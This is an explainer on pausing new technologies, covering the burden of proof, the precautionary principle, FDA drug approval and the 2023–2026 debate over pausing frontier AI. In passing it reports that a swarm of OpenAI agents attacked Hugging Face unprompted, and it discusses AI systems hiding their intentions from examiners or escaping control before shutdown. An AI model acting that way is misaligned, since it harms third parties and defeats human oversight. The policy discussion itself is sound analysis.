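# Reference Classes and Historical Analogies in Decisions to Pause a Technology

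## What does it mean to presume for or against a pause?

The default presumption is whether a technology may go ahead when nobody has proved it safe or harmful. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so even a harmless drug has to wait for evidence. A company may release a new phone app without first showing that it is safe, so a harmful app can go ahead until somebody produces evidence against it.

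Defaults matter most when evidence is thin. It nearly always is when people argue about pausing a new technology, so they rely on comparisons. Comparing advanced AI to a medicine suggests that it should wait, and comparing it to an app suggests that it need not, even before anyone has described what AI systems do. People have argued this way about nuclear power, genetic engineering and industrial chemicals, and the liveliest such arguments today are about AI.

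The present round of calls for a pause began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. The letter, which has more than 31,000 signatures, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. In October 2025, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The heads of the leading companies later gave partial support. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when nobody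 could say what to do with the extra time. His view changed because AI was starting to build its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Within hours of Amodei's call, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", according to Mint's *Sam Altman backs Anthropic over slowing down AI development*.

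### Pauses, moratoria, bans and approvals

These proposals differ in what they call a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a September 2023 online debate in which the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what they meant by "pause".

A pause here means a temporary stop to developing or releasing a technology, with a stated end date or a condition for resuming. One company can do it alone. In August 2026, according to Mint, Altman announced that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training so that it could meet its standards for alignment, security and monitoring. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.) A moratorium is a binding or voluntary pause that a government, a treaty body or a profession declares. Under the proposal in the 2023 letter, laboratories would pause, and governments would impose a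 moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly.

A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for resuming, so anyone who wants to end it has to change the law. The superintelligence statement calls for a "prohibition" but names two conditions for ending it: broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. That makes it a call for a moratorium, though one that could easily last for ever. In a speech on 2 December 2026, covered in Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders asked separately for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

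People most easily confuse a pause with a ban when they look for precedents. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that society had "hit pause" on other technologies, and gave as examples human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities in order to study them. Only gain-of-function research was clearly paused. The US government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and lifted the restriction in 2017. Laws against cloning people mostly have no end date, and the rejection of eugenics is not meant to be temporary.

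Pre-market approval bars a company from selling or releasing a product until a regulator accepts evidence about it. This can feel like a pause to the company, but a drug company can end its wait by satisfying the regulator about its own drug. Under a pause, even a company with excellent evidence must wait with everyone else until the end date arrives or the general condition is met.

Another option is to slow down, which Amodei says he wants. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wants the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, and he wants Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train later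 ones for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself was delaying the start of training for a new model by at least six weeks. Each of these is a pause, if a narrow one. Critics find them far too narrow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, focused on a smaller commitment, that for 14 days after training a new frontier model Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after reading the details he changed the 50 to 85.

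### Who must prove what, and how firmly

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence that would overturn the default presumption, and it falls on whoever wants something other than the default. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence has to be. The two can vary separately. For example, a regulator might put the burden on the developer but accept fairly weak evidence, or put it on the objector but require only reasonable grounds for concern.

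The 2023 letter put a heavy burden on developers, who were to use the pause to write safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase that echoes the standard for a criminal conviction. In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute claimed ample legal precedent and gave as its example the OECD's AI principles, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much lower bar, because it allows risks that most people consider reasonable, such as the risk posed by every car on the road.

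The AI researcher Nora Belrose started from the opposite presumption. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she argued that because societies do not enforce pauses on most new technologies, those who want a moratorium on AI must make the case for it and clearly show that its benefits would significantly outweigh its drawbacks. In 2023, neither her side nor the letter's could have met the standard the other set, so the choice of default would have decided the dispute.

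There is a simple way to see what a sensible standard depends on. Two mistakes are possible: a false alarm, which is a restriction or warning about something that turns out to be safe, and a missed hazard, which is a technology that goes ahead and turns out to be seriously harmful. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is seriously harmful, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed hazard. Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and going ahead has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Waiting is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

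*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If pausing a safe technology and missing a hazard are equally bad, a pause is warranted when the probability of a hazard, *p*, exceeds 50%. If missing a hazard is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, to 0.1%. These thresholds apply only if waiting prevents the harm, which opponents of an AI pause deny. Using them also requires a value for *p*, which nobody has for a new technology.

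Existing law does not apply one default to everything. The table gives the position in the United States, in outline.

| Field | If nobody proves anything | What changes that |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The drug waits | The company shows the FDA that the drug is safe and effective |
| Nuclear plants | The plant waits | The applicant satisfies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and receives a licence |
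| Aircraft | The design waits | The manufacturer shows the Federal Aviation Administration that the design meets its safety standards |
| Industrial chemicals | A new chemical waits; one already in use stays in use | The Environmental Protection Agency clears the new chemical, or finds an unreasonable risk in the old one |
| Software | The product goes ahead | A court or an agency acts against it, usually after release |

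The rows are less firm than they look, because someone has to decide which row a product belongs in. An article in The Progressive describes mental health chatbots that are released as "wellness" tools and so escape the scrutiny patients would expect for a source of health advice. Frontier models have so far fallen mostly in the software row. An October 2026 opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams argues for moving them out of it, pointing out that Congress required federal licences when it opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954, and that no such licensing exists for frontier AI.

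### Reference classes and analogies

Suppose a town council wants to know how long its new library will take to build. The architect adds up the stages: four months for the foundations, six for the structure and five for fitting out, or fifteen in all. This is the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case. A councillor ignores the plans and looks up the last twenty public buildings in the county. Half of them took more than two years, and sixteen finished late. This is the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The twenty buildings are the reference class, the set of past cases the councillor groups the library with. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome, so the base rate of lateness here is 80%.

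A second councillor remembers that the next town built a library on the same wet clay, with the same contractor, and that it took three years. This is an analogy, an inference from one or a few known cases to a new one based on relevant features they share. The shared clay may well matter more than anything in the county's records, but it may also be just a memorable coincidence.

The councillor with the records could be misled too. Most of the twenty buildings were schools, and a class limited to libraries might have only three members and a different base rate. If the county keeps no file on projects it abandoned halfway, its record will look better than it really is. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when some kinds of cases are more likely than others to be recorded.

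People arguing about pausing AI seldom say which kind of reasoning they are using. Belrose takes the outside view when she assigns the burden of proof. Her reference class is new technologies, where the base rate of pauses is low, but that rate cannot by itself show that societies were right to pause so rarely. Elsewhere in the same essay she takes the inside view. The computing power that a given sum buys had been doubling every two and a half years, so by the end of a ten-year pause that did not restrict hardware, the same sum would buy about sixteen times as much. Developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ended. This argument does not rely on past technologies, so a critic has to answer it with facts about chips.

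### Three uses of a comparison

A comparison can be evidence about how dangerous a technology is, who should have to prove what, or whether stopping it is feasible. These uses are easy to confuse because people often use one familiar example for all three, even though it may favor a pause on one question and not on another.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for the pause its letter proposed. At Asilomar, scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) agreed on rules for resuming them. This is encouraging evidence that researchers can stop and start again, but the disasters they feared from those experiments never came. A reader who takes Asilomar as a guide to both the feasibility of an AI pause and the danger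 of AI should conclude that a pause is possible and probably unnecessary.

The comparison with medicines supports waiting mainly on the burden of proof. Its support is weaker on danger, because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it and the regulator can withdraw it, whereas the signatories of the AI letters fear irreversible harm to everyone. Its support is also limited on feasibility, because a medicines regulator controls what companies sell, and an AI developer might train a dangerous model and never sell it.

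Amodei has used comparisons mainly to choose a remedy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, he wrote that the best analogy for now was to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He concluded that outside experts should test the most powerful models and that the government should be able to block the ones that fail. The burden of proof here differs slightly from aviation's. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets the standard, while under Amodei's proposal the government could block a model once an assessment had found unacceptable risks. A model with inconclusive test results would presumably be released. Amodei added that later systems might be more like weaponizable nuclear materials and require harsher measures.

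The answers differ most when AI is compared to nuclear weapons. If AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, the case for stopping is strong. But Belrose used the same comparison to argue that a worldwide pause is unachievable, because the major powers rushed to build the bomb and stand to gain even more from AI. She rejected the international ban on chemical weapons as a precedent because those weapons offer a far smaller military advantage.

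In the comments under the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader argued that the spread of nuclear weapons had been mostly contained without a world government. Another replied that the bomb had been kept from some weaker countries but not from the powerful ones, and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no one could name a very powerful and immediately useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. The first commenter proposed human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was quite what the challenger had in mind. The United Nations declaration on cloning that he cited is not binding. He also objected that the bet set a harder test than his proposal did, because it required a successful ban on a whole technology, while he was asking for a moratorium on untested systems, with an exception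 for any that developers could show to be safe.

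## Who has had to prove a new technology safe or dangerous?

Belrose put the burden of proof on people who want a moratorium, because societies do not pause most new technologies. Her essay was part of the September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good. Commenters argued at length about the same premise under another contribution, Holly Elmore's "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public", which EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* dates to 20 September.

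Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and runs the American branch of PauseAI, a protest movement. She wants an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on developing frontier models until it is safe to proceed. She wrote that companies can currently carry on until somebody proves their product too dangerous, and she wanted to move the burden of proof to its "rightful place", on the companies. In a later interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she complained that many people in technology think developers may build whatever they want unless others have a huge, compelling reason to stop them. She thinks there is such a reason, but she also wants governments to stop development first and let it resume once they have worked out whether it is safe.

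### The argument from custom

One commenter asked Elmore why the companies were the rightful place for the burden. This critic's case has four steps:

1. Societies have let inventors go ahead with almost every new technology, and have imposed controls later, once many people were using it and the harm had become visible. This happened with the insecticide DDT, the industrial chemicals called PCBs, leaded petrol and asbestos.
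2. Only a few fields, such as food and medicine, require companies to prove safety first, and the requirement is recent. US law has demanded proof that drugs are safe only since 1938.
3. When nobody yet knows whether a new technology is dangerous, the usual rule should apply to it.
4. So anyone who wants a stricter rule for AI has to show that AI is different.

The critic never stated the third step, but the conclusion depends on it. They added that societies would have lost a great deal of innovation if every inventor had first had to prove safety. They still wanted AI to be regulated, with targeted rules against foreseeable harms, written after people had got to know the technology. They doubted that OpenAI should have to prove its next model, GPT-5, safe before releasing it.

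Elmore had also cited a poll in which 82% of American adults wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI. Her critic responded with the example of genetically modified food. In a survey of 20 countries, 70% of Russians and 62% of Italians called it unsafe, despite decades of research and a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. This is a good reason not to let opinion polls decide whether a product is safe. It doesn't much affect who should supply the evidence, since expert regulators could demand proof from developers without consulting the public.

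The history in the first step is broadly right, but the four examples are odd choices for defending the custom, because each is a hazard that societies were slow to act on. Public health scientists objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s, and most countries kept selling it for at least another fifty years. These cases show that societies have usually acted late, and suggest that acting late served them badly.

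### From what people did to what they should do

To argue from past custom to a present duty, the critic needs a reason to think the custom is good. One possible reason is its overall record. A commenter on Elmore's follow-up essay, *The technology bucket error*, defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb, like "lying is bad". Such a rule has exceptions, but a person who follows it needs strong evidence before making one.

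Another commenter pointed out that someone could accept the rule that technology generally turns out well and still want to stop. If AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90% chance of wonderful results, it would fit the rule, but the risk might still be far too high. By the threshold given earlier, waiting is the better choice at 10% if missing the hazard is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. A good average record therefore cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof.

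Another possible reason is that people find out what a technology does by using it. *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, a response to the 2023 letter in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes this argument. Under the letter's proposal, developers would build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. According to the magazine, this requires nearly perfect foresight, which people are terrible at. It cites the failed predictions that famine would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s and that world oil production would peak in 2006.

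Some of its other examples are optimistic forecasts that failed, such as colonies on the Moon and nuclear power generating most of the world's electricity. People who forecast this badly cannot be sure that a technology is safe either. The argument about learning is stronger. The magazine quotes Altman, who wanted OpenAI to release less powerful systems first so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right". That is sensible as long as the early mistakes are survivable and resemble the later ones. Society as a whole survived its mistakes with asbestos, but people still took decades to learn from them.

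### What manufacturers already have to show

The first commenter to reply to Elmore's critic wrote that the custom has changed, and that for the past half century or so Western countries have made manufacturers and designers ensure that their products are safe. Houses, bridges, consumer electronics and children's toys need certification, and most countries license engineers. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, made a related complaint at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when he contrasted AI companies with drug makers.

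The critic answered that such rules rest on decades of experience and came only after people had seen harm. The history of toy regulation supports this. Congress required independent safety testing of children's products in 2008, after a run of recalls over lead paint in 2007. The other commenter objected that modern engineers are supposed to list the risks before they build anything, and asked, with some sarcasm, whether decades of computers failing to do what people wanted might count as experience.

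The same commenter claimed that the law already holds producers liable for dangers they knew about, and that an AI developer who ignored an obvious risk would be criminally negligent. This overstates the law. A company that ignores a known danger is far more likely to face a civil lawsuit than a prosecution, and in a negligence suit the injured person normally has to prove the company was at fault. So liability mostly leaves the burden of proof on the public, and it applies after the harm has happened.

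American chemical regulation also fits poorly with the claim that makers now bear the burden of proof. Wagner and Walker (2020) wrote that chemical manufacturers were not legally required to test their own products for toxicity, and that more than 40,000 largely unanalyzed chemicals were on sale. The work fell mainly to the Environmental Protection Agency, which they called underfunded and understaffed. A new chemical still has to wait for the agency's clearance, so the default can be to wait even when someone other than the maker has to find the evidence.

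Another Forum commenter suspected that people from the technology industry find a pause shocking because their industry has been almost unregulated, while drug companies, architects and makers of food additives are used to asking permission. But even in regulated fields, most new products belong to a familiar kind. An inspector who certifies a toy knows roughly how toys hurt children. Nobody knew how the first asbestos products could hurt people, and the argument about AI concerns products at that stage.

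Incentives are a better reason than custom for putting the burden of proof on makers. Companies that build AI systems know the most about them and are best placed to test them, but if outsiders have to prove danger, the companies have a reason not to look for it. The commenter who made this point also thought it perverse to protect innovation by copying how regulation happened long ago.

Even so, somebody has to check the evidence that makers produce. In 1973 Monsanto, which made PCBs, said its own extensive animal studies had persuaded government agencies to let some uses continue. Investigators found that the laboratory testing PCBs for Monsanto had fabricated data.

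### Dragons and livestock

Another commenter found it bizarre that anyone should have to prove AI is different from other technologies. They compared this to demanding proof, in a discussion about moving livestock, that transporting a dragon is different, even though dragons are massive, fly and breathe fire. The commenter wrote that AI can invent other technologies, give strategic advice, act autonomously and copy itself, so it plainly needs its own analysis.

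Elmore's critic replied that a person who points to the fire has met the burden of proof, because the fire is the proof, and hasn't shifted the burden to anyone else. Perhaps AI's opponents had met it too, but the critic thought that most of their arguments were still abstract and theoretical, and that such arguments were notoriously unreliable.

This reply is a large concession. If a short list of properties is enough to take dragons out of the livestock class, the burden of proof is easy to meet, and custom settles the question only until somebody produces the list. Everyone agrees about what dragons can do, however, whereas several of the abilities on the AI list were still predictions in 2023. The critic accepted that AI would eventually have them and that governments should probably regulate it heavily then. The remaining dispute was whether to impose controls before or after the abilities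 appeared.

In *The technology bucket error*, Elmore objected to using "technology" as a reference class. Ploughs, butterfly hair clips and computer viruses are all technologies, and she saw no useful trend in whether such a mixture turns out well or badly. She suggested that "weapon" or "alien mind" would describe advanced AI just as accurately and would lead to different forecasts. Her labels have the same problem as "technology", because someone still has to show that AI resembles a weapon more than a plough.

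### When the warning is of extinction

Another reply was that almost no earlier technology could plausibly be called a "non-Pascalian existential risk", particularly one that people knew about in advance. An existential risk threatens human extinction or something comparably final. An argument is "Pascalian" if a minute probability counts only because the stakes are enormous, as in the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The commenter could think of three possible exceptions: nuclear weapons, certain bioweapons research, and maybe the CFCs in refrigerators.

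A writer preparing a magazine article asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade, and described the answers in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. These numbers are poor evidence of the actual risk, because people who expect a disaster are more likely to take a job preventing it, but they do show that these people's fear doesn't come from multiplying a tiny chance by a vast loss.

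Elmore's critic objected that this reply assumes AI is dangerous in order to explain why developers must prove it safe, when the question was who should bear the burden of proof before anyone knows. The objection is correct if the claim is that developers must prove AI safe because it *is* dangerous, but not if the claim is only that they must do so because there is a serious warning that it *may* be, since such a warning can come before anyone knows whether AI is dangerous.

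*Big bang, low bar* (2023) sets out the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The threshold for waiting also falls as the potential damage grows.

The modest claim also addresses the worry about stifled innovation. A rule that applied only to technologies with a credible warning of extinction would have covered at most three earlier ones, according to the commenter's list. But the commenter drew up that list with hindsight. People have warned of the end of the world many times, and regulators would need to know at the time which warnings were credible.

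Some of the disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable rather than about evidence. A philosopher notes in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* that it is often unclear whether people who dismiss AI risk are confident that it is negligible or think it acceptable to ignore even if it is not. Elmore's critic relied on the first position in calling the arguments unreliable, and on something closer to the second in wanting to wait for concrete harm. Better evidence about AI could change the first position, but the second depends on how much weight a person gives to an uncertain catastrophe.

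*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a more recent essay on the Forum, argues that even a threat to the human species would not set AI apart. Farming wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures, which would have felt like the end of the world to the people in them. The essay also compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, arguing that AI will eventually drive the vast majority of innovation and improvements in living standards. The farming comparison is a strange defence of going ahead, since hunter-gatherers who foresaw what was coming would have had good reason to demand proof of safety. The defence works only for readers who share the essay's moral view that a future populated mainly by digital minds could be worth the loss of the present world.

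### A burden in two stages

One commenter proposed dividing the burden of proof. People who worry about AI must first show that it could in principle be dangerous, and then each manufacturer must show that its own system is safe. The commenter gave the example of nuclear weapons. Digging up ore and refining it sounds harmless to somebody who knows no physics, so the people who are worried must first explain the danger. Once they have made the theoretical case, the states building the weapons should have to show that the potential for accidents is low, even if no bomb has yet been tested or used.

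Elmore's critic said this made sense. The critic and the commenter could agree on the structure because it leaves open how much evidence each stage requires. The commenter thought that people worried about AI had already passed the first stage and cited surveys, which are much weaker evidence than the physics of a chain reaction. Another participant asked the critic whether a single case of an AI system escaping control before people shut it down would justify regulating before training. That was hypothetical in 2023. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came close to such a case. It is far better first-stage evidence than any survey, although it does not show that AI could cause extinction. The critic can point to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 without a catastrophe.

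The second stage can be much harder to pass than the first. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that he saw no way to prove a new AI system safe in a strict sense, since the main worry is that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could meet that standard in decades, let alone in six months. If he is right, a plausible argument that AI *could* be dangerous would be enough for an indefinite ban. A regulator could avoid this by asking for evidence that the risk is below a stated level, but it would have to choose the level and find a way to measure the risk.

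The critic objected that the two-stage scheme does not support a pause. To the critic, a pause seemed to require developers to prove that AI in the abstract can be safe. "An FDA for new AIs" would require them to prove only that particular systems are safe, which is what the second stage calls for. The critic admitted that the line between the two requirements was blurry, but thought the distinction favored targeted regulation.

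One argument for judging all frontier AI models together was that countries do not sign a separate treaty for each design of nuclear weapon. This makes sense if the danger comes from something the models share, such as being enormous neural networks that nobody can interpret. But a shared mechanism does not by itself show that a regulator must judge everything together. Nuclear power stations all depend on chain reactions, and regulators license them one at a time.

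Another commenter called the difference between a pause and licensing mainly semantic, arguing that in any actual system a developer could still prove its own model safe and go ahead. That depends on the terms of the pause. The 2023 letter's six-month stop would not exempt a laboratory that had good evidence of safety. The superintelligence statement requires broad scientific consensus, which no company can supply by testing its own model. The critic's objection applies to both proposals. It does not apply to a moratorium that exempts any system shown to be safe, but such a moratorium is pre-market approval.

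The distinction also weakens the earlier a regulator steps in. A developer seeking permission to release a model can test the finished model, but one seeking permission to train a model can offer evidence only about its methods and about similar models, which is mostly evidence about the kind. Elmore complained in the interview that the companies' approach of developing a system and then evaluating it requires them to build things they do not know to be safe. If the danger can begin during training, as she fears, asking for proof about each product comes close to asking for proof about the kind. If the danger begins only with release, the critic's case for licensing is much stronger.

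### Precaution and permission

Both sides were applying principles older than the debate about AI. Elmore's is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The best-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not shift the burden of proof, so Elmore's critic could accept it without giving up any of the four steps.

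The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, sets out the strong form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and says the activity's proponent, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Elmore wants something close to this for AI.

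The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids everything, because precautions also carry risks. For example, Barnett argued that advanced AI could speed up cures for disease, so a long pause might cause deaths, as might a reckless release. A supporter of the strong form can reply that an AI catastrophe would be worse, but that reply requires comparing harms and their probabilities, which the principle does not supply.

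Permissionless innovation is the opposing principle. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, set it out in a 2014 book of that name. It holds that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and that society can deal with most problems if they arise. Elmore's critic argued much the same without using the term.

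Thierer's principle and the Wingspread Statement both allow evidence of danger to affect how a technology is treated. Under the Wingspread Statement, if an activity "raises threats", its maker must then prove it safe. Thierer expects the objector to make a compelling case against the technology. The two-stage proposal resembles the Wingspread Statement with a more explicit first step, and requiring very strong evidence at that step would bring it close to Thierer's principle.

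Thierer also accepts that some precaution may be necessary against harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Advocates of an AI pause believe the harm they fear would be irreversible and catastrophic, but in 2023 Elmore's critic saw nothing tangible or immediate about it. Elmore told The Inside View that she was not counting on any warning before the disaster itself. If there is no warning, the harm will become tangible only when it is too late to prevent.

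## What follows if AI is treated like a new medicine?

Elmore's critic preferred "an FDA for new AIs" to a pause, and in 2026 a White House adviser and a Nobel laureate called for something similar. People who use the phrase usually mean that a company should have to prove its product safe before selling it. Drug approval is more complicated, and some of the complications matter a great deal when people apply it to AI.

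### How a drug gets approved

A drug company first tests a compound on cells and animals to find out whether it is poisonous and what dose might be low enough to try on people. It then sends the results and a plan for human trials to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, and an ethics board agrees, the trials can start. American drug law therefore contains both defaults, since a company can test a drug on people unless the FDA objects but can't sell it until the FDA consents.

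| Stage | What happens | Usual length | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly to check safety and dose | Several months | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | Several months to 2 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients take part, usually with a comparison group | 1 to 4 years | 58% |
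| Review | FDA staff examine all the evidence | 8 to 12 months | 91% |

The success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group that studied drug programs between 2011 and 2020. Together, they mean about 8% of drugs entering phase 1 reach the market. Those that did took an average of 10.5 years from the start of phase 1. Not all the others were dangerous or useless, because companies also drop drugs they don't expect to make money.

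Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten estimated that the median cost of developing a drug approved from 2009 to 2018 was about $985 million, including the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years. An earlier estimate by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, based on confidential company data, was $2.6 billion.

The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, so an approved drug can still do harm. Chemotherapy drugs are approved despite side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache treatment. The FDA also knows that trials can miss rare harms. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has liver failure. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^3000, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1 in 1,000. A drug with that risk could show no cases in a trial this large and then cause liver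 failure in about 20,000 of its first 20 million users.

The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports after a drug goes on sale, and it can require new warnings or withdraw approval. Even these safeguards can be slow. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

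### How the default was reversed

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new drug without testing it. In 1937 a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is a poison. The company checked only the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none.

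The law that Congress passed the next year moved the burden of proof to companies, which had to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But release was still the default, because a company could normally go ahead if the agency did nothing for 60 days.

Thalidomide changed that. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often with missing or shortened limbs. In September 1960, the application to sell it in the United States went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA. She found the evidence weak and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She was still asking when the German company withdrew the drug in November 1961.

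In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold. Previously, a company could sell a drug if the FDA didn't object. Congress also required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and believed that patients were paying for useless products, and the thalidomide scandal helped his bill pass.

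The same law also tightened control over testing. While Kelsey was holding up the application, the American company gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the country, which a rule about sales could not have prevented.

Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide supports the case for making AI companies prove safety. When she first turned down the application, nobody had yet identified the birth defects the drug caused. She insisted on decent evidence, and this protected thousands of families. But her delay worked because other countries, including Germany, were using the drug and eventually discovered the harm. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe everywhere, regulators could not wait for another country to discover the danger first.

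### The deaths nobody sees

A regulator can err by approving a bad drug (a missed hazard) or by delaying a good one (a false alarm). People harmed by a bad drug can be identified, and their families may testify before Congress, while people who die waiting for a good drug usually don't know that it could have saved them. President Kennedy gave FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey a medal for holding up thalidomide, but an official who approves a good drug six months early can expect no such award. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious even when they care equally about both mistakes.

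In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the 1962 law had cost consumers. He found that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He saw little sign that the average quality of new drugs had improved, and concluded that the law had hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

Peltzman's study is suggestive but not decisive. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and he judged the drugs' quality largely from how demand changed as doctors gained experience with them. The FDA later reviewed some 3,400 products it had let through between 1938 and 1962 and judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years, so demand was a poor guide to whether a drug worked.

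Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites beta blockers, a family of heart drugs, as an example of how slow approval can lead to deaths. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. According to the newsletter, experts estimate that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

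Delays like that are avoidable even when drugs must wait for approval. After Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in 1992, reviews became much faster. By the 2000s, most of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe reached Americans first. But hurried reviews can miss dangers. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, found with colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

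In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how cautious the regulator should be for 25 deadly diseases. Trials normally use a threshold that gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. The researchers looked for the threshold that would do the least expected harm, counting both the patients who get a bad drug and those who miss a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

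The FDA was far too strict with some drugs and slightly too lenient with others. The difference arises because dying patients have less to lose from a risky drug. Whether this supports a strict or a lenient rule for AI depends on how badly off one thinks the world would be without it. A healthy society that risks extinction for faster economic growth is taking a terrible gamble. Someone who expects civilization to collapse without AI may see it more the way a pancreatic cancer patient sees an experimental drug.

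### Is an overcautious regulator good enough?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts most of the complaints about the FDA. In *Pause For Thought* he wrote that approval is so expensive that very few new medicines get through, and that unnecessary delays kill hundreds of thousands of people. But the medicines that do get through are mostly safe and effective. He compared this to San Francisco, where officials approve so little housing that thousands of people are homeless, but nobody complains that bad houses are widespread.

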